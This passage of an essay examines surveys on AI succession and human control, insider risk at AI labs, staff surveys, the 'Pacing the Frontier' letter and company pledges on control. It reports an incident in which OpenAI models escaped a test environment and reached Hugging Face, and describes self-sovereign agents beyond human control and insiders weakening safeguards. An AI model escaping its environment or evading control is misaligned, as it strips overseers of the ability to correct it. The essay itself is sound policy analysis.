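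Even taken at face value, the 41% would show support for AI government, which a handoverist could share, but not for AI replacing humanity, which the question didn't mention. Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* covers a Yahoo and YouGov poll that did concern the end of humanity, but its headline result is a forecast, and people who expect AI to destroy humanity rarely want it to.

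*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) studied 2,507 people in Britain and the United States and found that they thought human extinction needs to be prevented. However, they didn't regard it as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wipes out humanity but allows recovery. They may have been thinking mainly of the deaths. If so, they might object less to a succession in which nobody is killed and people gradually stop having children, and pollsters would have to ask about that separately.

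### Which comparisons are sound

Researchers and the public have answered the same questions about when AIs will have experiences, how people should treat such AIs, and whether developers should build them. In these surveys, the two groups never answered the same question about government by AI, the replacement of humanity, or keeping AI in general under human control.

Comparing answers to different questions can reverse a result. When asked whether conscious AIs should act freely, 57% of researchers and 51% of the public disagreed, so the public was, if anything, slightly less supportive of human control. Comparing the researchers' 57% with the 81% of Americans who want to keep AI under human control would instead make the public look 24 points more supportive.

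It would be just as misleading to compare AP-NORC's 81%, which concerns government priorities, with Andrew Critch's guess that up to 10% of developers would be content with human extinction. The Rasmussen figure also doesn't show that young voters are four times as keen on AI rule as developers are. The open-ended answers aren't comparable either. In the University College London survey, 4.0% of all the researchers who answered named alignment or control as their main worry, while Pew's 17% is a share of only those people who already thought the risks were high.

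Even where the questions are worded identically, the people answering them differ in more than their jobs. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 85% of the researchers were men, compared with 48% of the public, and 68% were 35 or younger, compared with 32%. Fewer than half of the researchers lived in North America. Some of the gap over building conscious AIs may therefore come from age, sex or nationality. Comparing researchers with members of the public who are similar in these respects would show how much comes from working on AI.

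## What the findings mean for the governance of AI

Developers have no right to hand the future to AI on humanity's behalf, however many or few of them want to. Even if nobody in the industry favoured succession, developers could still lose control of AI by accident or while chasing profits. The number of successionists matters more to the arguments that even a handful of them could do great harm in key positions, and that companies should find out where their staff stand and publish the answers.

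### Whose consent a handover would need

The case for keeping the decision away from developers is that a handover could be irreversible and would affect everyone, that most people oppose it, and that nobody should impose an irreversible change on people who oppose it.

It is easy to argue that giving an AI the final say over civilisation would be irreversible, because the AI would also have the final say over whether to give it back. Smaller handovers can be easier to reverse, as when a hospital that lets an AI schedule its operations goes back to scheduling them by hand a month later. But if hospitals, banks and armies all hand work to AI and their staff forget how to do it, going back may become impossible without anyone having decided that it should. This is a problem for proposals to put a handover to a vote, because there may be no clear point at which to hold one.

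The evidence that most people oppose a handover to AI is weaker than it looks. About eight in ten Americans want their government to make human control of AI a priority, but the pollsters didn't mention a permanent transfer of power, and Americans are only about 4% of the people it would affect. The case for requiring developers to get permission doesn't depend on majority opposition, however. If 60% of the world's people came to favour AI rule, developers would have a good reason to ask for permission, but they would still need to get it, just as a surgeon needs a patient's agreement even for an operation that most patients want.

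Consent could also justify handing control to AI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls human control "non-negotiable", which, read strictly, would forbid a handover that everyone had freely chosen. People who argue from consent can't take that position, because a well-informed public might one day agree to a handover. They can reasonably demand more than a bare majority, though, since a mistake would be permanent and people not yet born can't vote.

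It is harder to say who should decide instead of developers. When CFR, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035, only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. A slow and badly informed legislature might not choose better than developers would, but voters can replace legislators who choose badly, which they can't do with the board of an AI company.

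Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI speeds up its own development enough. Whoever ran that project, whether a company or a state, could then decide humanity's future without asking anyone else. Moving the work from a company to a government would therefore not be enough to secure the public's consent.

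AI researchers seem to prefer that the public get involved late. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), a report by UCL's Centre for Responsible Innovation on the University College London survey, says that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream". This is defensible for a translation app, because users can complain and developers can fix it, but it would be useless if humans irreversibly handed control to AI. Liability has the same weakness. O'Donovan and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the real-world impacts, but no court could hold anyone responsible once humans had lost the power to enforce its rulings.

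### Giving up the power to choose goals

Handoverists can agree that the public must consent and still ask what people would lose under a benevolent AI. Chin and colleagues offer a good answer. They define control as setting and achieving goals, and they distinguish the entity that sets the goals from the system it uses to achieve them. If citizens decide they want shorter hospital queues and AIs work out how to shorten them, the citizens are still in control, even if they couldn't follow or direct what the AIs do. Under the godlike AI that Scott Alexander imagines, people might get shorter queues and everything else they would have asked for, but their requests would no longer determine what the AI did.

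On this account, an entity in control must be able to set goals and later change them. It also needs a system that can sense what is happening, decide what to do and act, with enough capacity to overcome obstacles. The system's parts must not pursue conflicting goals. An AI government could sense, decide, act and coordinate far better than any human government does, but humanity would still have lost control because it could no longer change the goals. Extinction is the extreme case, because humanity would no longer exist to set goals.

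Chin and colleagues discuss a 2022 argument by the philosopher Sven Nyholm that control is sometimes not worth having, because self-control is usually good but control over others can amount to slavery. This is a serious concern about keeping conscious AIs under human control. But a civilisation that chooses its own goals is much closer to exercising self-control, so Nyholm's argument gives it little reason to give up that choice.

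The practical reason to keep human control over AI is that people correct their mistakes by changing their goals. If the British Parliament had given a perfectly obedient machine permanent goals in 1750, the machine might still be protecting the slave trade. A wise AI might have noticed the error and revised its goals, as a successionist will argue, but people would have had no way to overrule it if it hadn't.

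Giving up the choice of goals to AIs is therefore a risk in itself, even if they treat people well at first. A regulator who checks only whether each AI system is safe to use would miss this risk. Chin and colleagues cite work by Bales, who uses "disenfranchisement" to mean a future in which AI systems play the key role in deciding what happens to humanity. This could happen without violence and without any AI disobeying an order.

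### A few people in important posts

The insider argument starts from the fact that a few people at AI companies make decisions that could affect everyone. Suppose 20 people at a company can weaken the safeguards on its most powerful model, and the company chose them without regard to their views on succession. The table shows how likely it is that some of them are successionists.

| Share of successionists among developers | At least one of the 20 | At least three of the 20 |
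|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 33% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 88% | 32% |

Nobody knows what share of AI developers are successionists, but the share matters less than how many people it takes to do damage. Even 1% is worrying if one person can act alone, but if weakening a safeguard takes three people acting together, the risk nearly disappears unless the view is fairly common. A company can therefore get much of the protection it needs by requiring several people to approve dangerous steps, without asking what any of them believe. This assumes that successionists are scattered at random, and if they recruit their friends, three could easily end up on one team.

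An employee who wanted AI to take over may soon be able to do more alone to bring that about. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an essay in which Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, sketches "self-sovereign" AI agents that operate beyond human control, earn money and buy their own computing power. If such agents become possible, the employee might only have to release one. There are also less dramatic ways to help, such as testing a model less thoroughly for hidden goals or playing down a worrying result.

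Most jobs at an AI company offer little chance to act on successionist beliefs. A successionist who improves a data centre's cooling does the same work as a colleague who dreads AI rule. A successionist who expects worthy successors only in the distant future may even want today's systems tightly controlled. The nearest survey evidence concerns opinions rather than conduct. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who think AGI is inevitable were much more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The survey doesn't show that either opinion causes the other, or that either affects what people do.

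Company rules also limit what individuals can do, but leaders write those rules and can change a review process that gets in their way. The insider argument is therefore strongest for founders and chief executives. Jaron Lanier has said that the few believers hold positions of great influence. That would be alarming if it applied to these leaders, but it is only his impression.

The argument's main weakness is that people who want humans to stay in charge can also lose control of AI. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. OpenAI paused its testing to improve security, which suggests it was not trying to free its models. A chief executive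 who hates the idea of succession may still cut safety tests to keep up with a rival, so replacing every successionist in the industry with such people would not remove the danger.

### Asking staff and publishing the answers

If a few people's views could matter this much, it seems reasonable for companies building frontier systems to ask their staff and leaders what they think about AI replacing humanity or controlling the future, and to publish the results. These companies could survey nearly everyone who builds such systems, which would fill a gap because surveys of conference authors include few of those people.

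Whether screening people for their beliefs is illiberal depends on what the company does with the answers. An anonymous survey with published totals need not harm anyone. But requiring a particular answer for employment would punish people for a philosophical opinion, and would also work badly.

Suppose that 20 of a company's 1,000 employees are successionists, and the company asks all employees whether they are, recording their names with their answers. Five of the successionists answer honestly. Of the other 980 employees, 1%, or about 10 people, misread the question and say yes. The company has flagged about 15 people, about 10 of them wrongly, and the 15 successionists who lied still work there. They have also learned never to discuss the subject with colleagues, who might have changed the successionists' minds or noticed if they were planning something.

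Governments already screen people for sensitive work. The United States asks applicants for security clearances whether they have ever belonged to an organisation dedicated to overthrowing the government by force, and someone who only has doubts about democracy can answer no. An AI company could similarly make employees with access to its strongest models promise not to help an AI escape human control, and dismiss anyone who breaks the promise. Someone who thinks that conscious AIs should inherit the universe in a thousand years could make that promise sincerely.

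Leaders have a weaker claim to privacy. Voters expect candidates for office to explain what they would do with power, and the head of a frontier AI company may end up with more power than most ministers. It is fair to ask them publicly whether they would ever accept AI control of the future, and on what conditions. Lawyers will probably vet the answer, but employees and journalists can still quote it back to them later.

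AI companies should not run the staff survey themselves, because they could choose a question that flatters them, such as whether AI should benefit humanity, which nearly all their employees would agree with. Employees also have reason to be wary of answering their employer candidly. In an open letter in 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, as reported in South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. An outside body that used the same questions at every company and published the response rates would get more honest answers. It should not publish results for small teams, since a single yes in a team of six would lead people to try to find out who gave it.

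Even a good survey would probably protect the public less than letting staff speak freely about what their companies do. Outsiders can do little with a finding that 4% of safety testers find human extinction acceptable, but they can investigate a claim that managers skipped a safety test.

### How fast researchers want AI to advance

Surveys have asked AI researchers more directly about the pace of AI than about succession. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, 675 people chose the rate of global progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. They had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so falling behind a rival was not a concern. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Almost 16% chose "much faster", while fewer than 5% chose "much slower".

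The UCL team asked in mid-2024 whether AI "should be developed as quickly as possible". Four in ten researchers said no and 29% said yes, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). The two results are compatible, because a person could want faster progress than in 2023 and still reject "as quickly as possible", which leaves no room for safety checks.

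The October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers found more caution about the most advanced systems. Playtech reports that 39.2% wanted to slow their development, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. Support for slowing down has probably risen since 2023, given how much more capable AI has become, but comparing the 35% recorded then with the 55% who wanted to slow or pause in this survey can't show by how much. ESPAI asked about AI progress in general and didn't offer a pause, and the Cybernews sample was very small. Even if it had been random, the true share in favour of slowing or pausing could have been between about 45% and 64%. Some respondents specialise in alignment, and 43.7% were from Europe, compared with 21.4% from North America, where many of the companies developing these systems are based.

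Many of these researchers want to slow down for reasons that have little to do with AI taking over. As the biggest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose human misuse of AI, 28.2% chose effects on society such as the concentration of power, and 20.4% chose AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. Even if everyone in that last group wants a slowdown or a pause, about a third of all respondents want one but worry more about a different danger. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the survey, says that more than four in ten gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century.

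Many people who aren't researchers also want AI development to slow down. In CBS News' September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans mostly wanted it slowed but not stopped.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, people who work at the frontier companies made a public request in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement. The signers include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Notebookcheck.

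The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning development in which AI does much of the research. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this would prepare for future coordination without changing the pace now. Someone who wants development to continue at full speed today could therefore reasonably support the request. The Straits Times described a call for the government to help slow the release of the most advanced models, while Fortune (2026) more accurately described a request for tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary".

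Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* collects several signers' reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who polled researchers in conference corridors, wrote that going slower would help but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Ethan Perez of Anthropic wrote that safety teams already have to rush to prevent new risks every few months and will eventually meet problems they need more time to solve. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted AI companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

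By September, Pachocki was writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at maximum speed for much longer. That month, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a shared pacing framework. This demand was much stronger than the employees' request for tools.

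The employees' letter is good evidence that some people at the top of the industry are concerned about the speed of AI development, but weak evidence of how common that concern is, because people chose whether to sign and nobody counted those who refused. There is also no obvious total to compare the signatures with, since Google alone employs more than 100,000 people, most of whom don't build frontier AI. Some people who didn't sign may have agreed with much of the letter. Sam Altman didn't sign, for example, but he said in an interview published the same day that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

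Signing the statement also doesn't show what someone thinks about AI replacing humanity. The statement warns of AI development accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control" the resulting systems, and people who hope for a worthy successor could fear that as much as anyone.

Dan Faggella's own record is consistent with this. In *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, he describes his "Worthy Successor" interviews as exploring which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future", so he presumably thinks that some would not. He also hosts a series on AGI governance. It includes *Why AGI Demands New Global Coordination*, an interview with Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, though Faggella doesn't necessarily endorse Raskin's proposals. On regulation, he says in TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* that there should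 be "the right amount of it". That is too vague to count as a plan for slowing AI, but it isn't a call for speed at any cost.

People who want AI development to go faster are not necessarily successionists, since many just want better medicines sooner. To learn what the letter's signers think about succession, a pollster would have to ask what they want the extra time for. One signer might want to ensure that humans keep control for good, while another might want to ensure that the AIs that eventually take control are conscious and kind.

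### What companies have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" after it appeared, and companies have since made more specific promises about human control. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

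Microsoft's promise is useful, but it covers only a narrow kind of control. If the company keeps it, people will be able to switch its models off, but they could still gradually stop setting the goals.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they also proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human ability. Companies would agree on these limits and adjust them over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding a limit.

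Read literally, the statement rules out both successionism and handoverism, but it doesn't require OpenAI to sacrifice anything until the company has to choose between control and a more powerful model. Someone will then have to judge whether the new model would mean giving up control, and a company that has spent billions on it will be tempted to decide that it wouldn't. The proposed limits would make the promise more credible if people outside the companies decided when a developer had reached them.

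These statements reveal little about what staff think, because leaders write them with customers and regulators in mind. Microsoft's code applies to its models and doesn't cover the opinions of the people who train them. The dispute at Anthropic suggests that staff may not share their chief executive's view. A clear promise may attract recruits who agree with it, and it gives employees something to cite if a manager later proposes to break it. But such a promise also makes employees' views harder to measure. An OpenAI employee who favours succession now has to contradict the chief executive to say so, so a survey there could find fewer successionists than before even if nobody had changed their mind.
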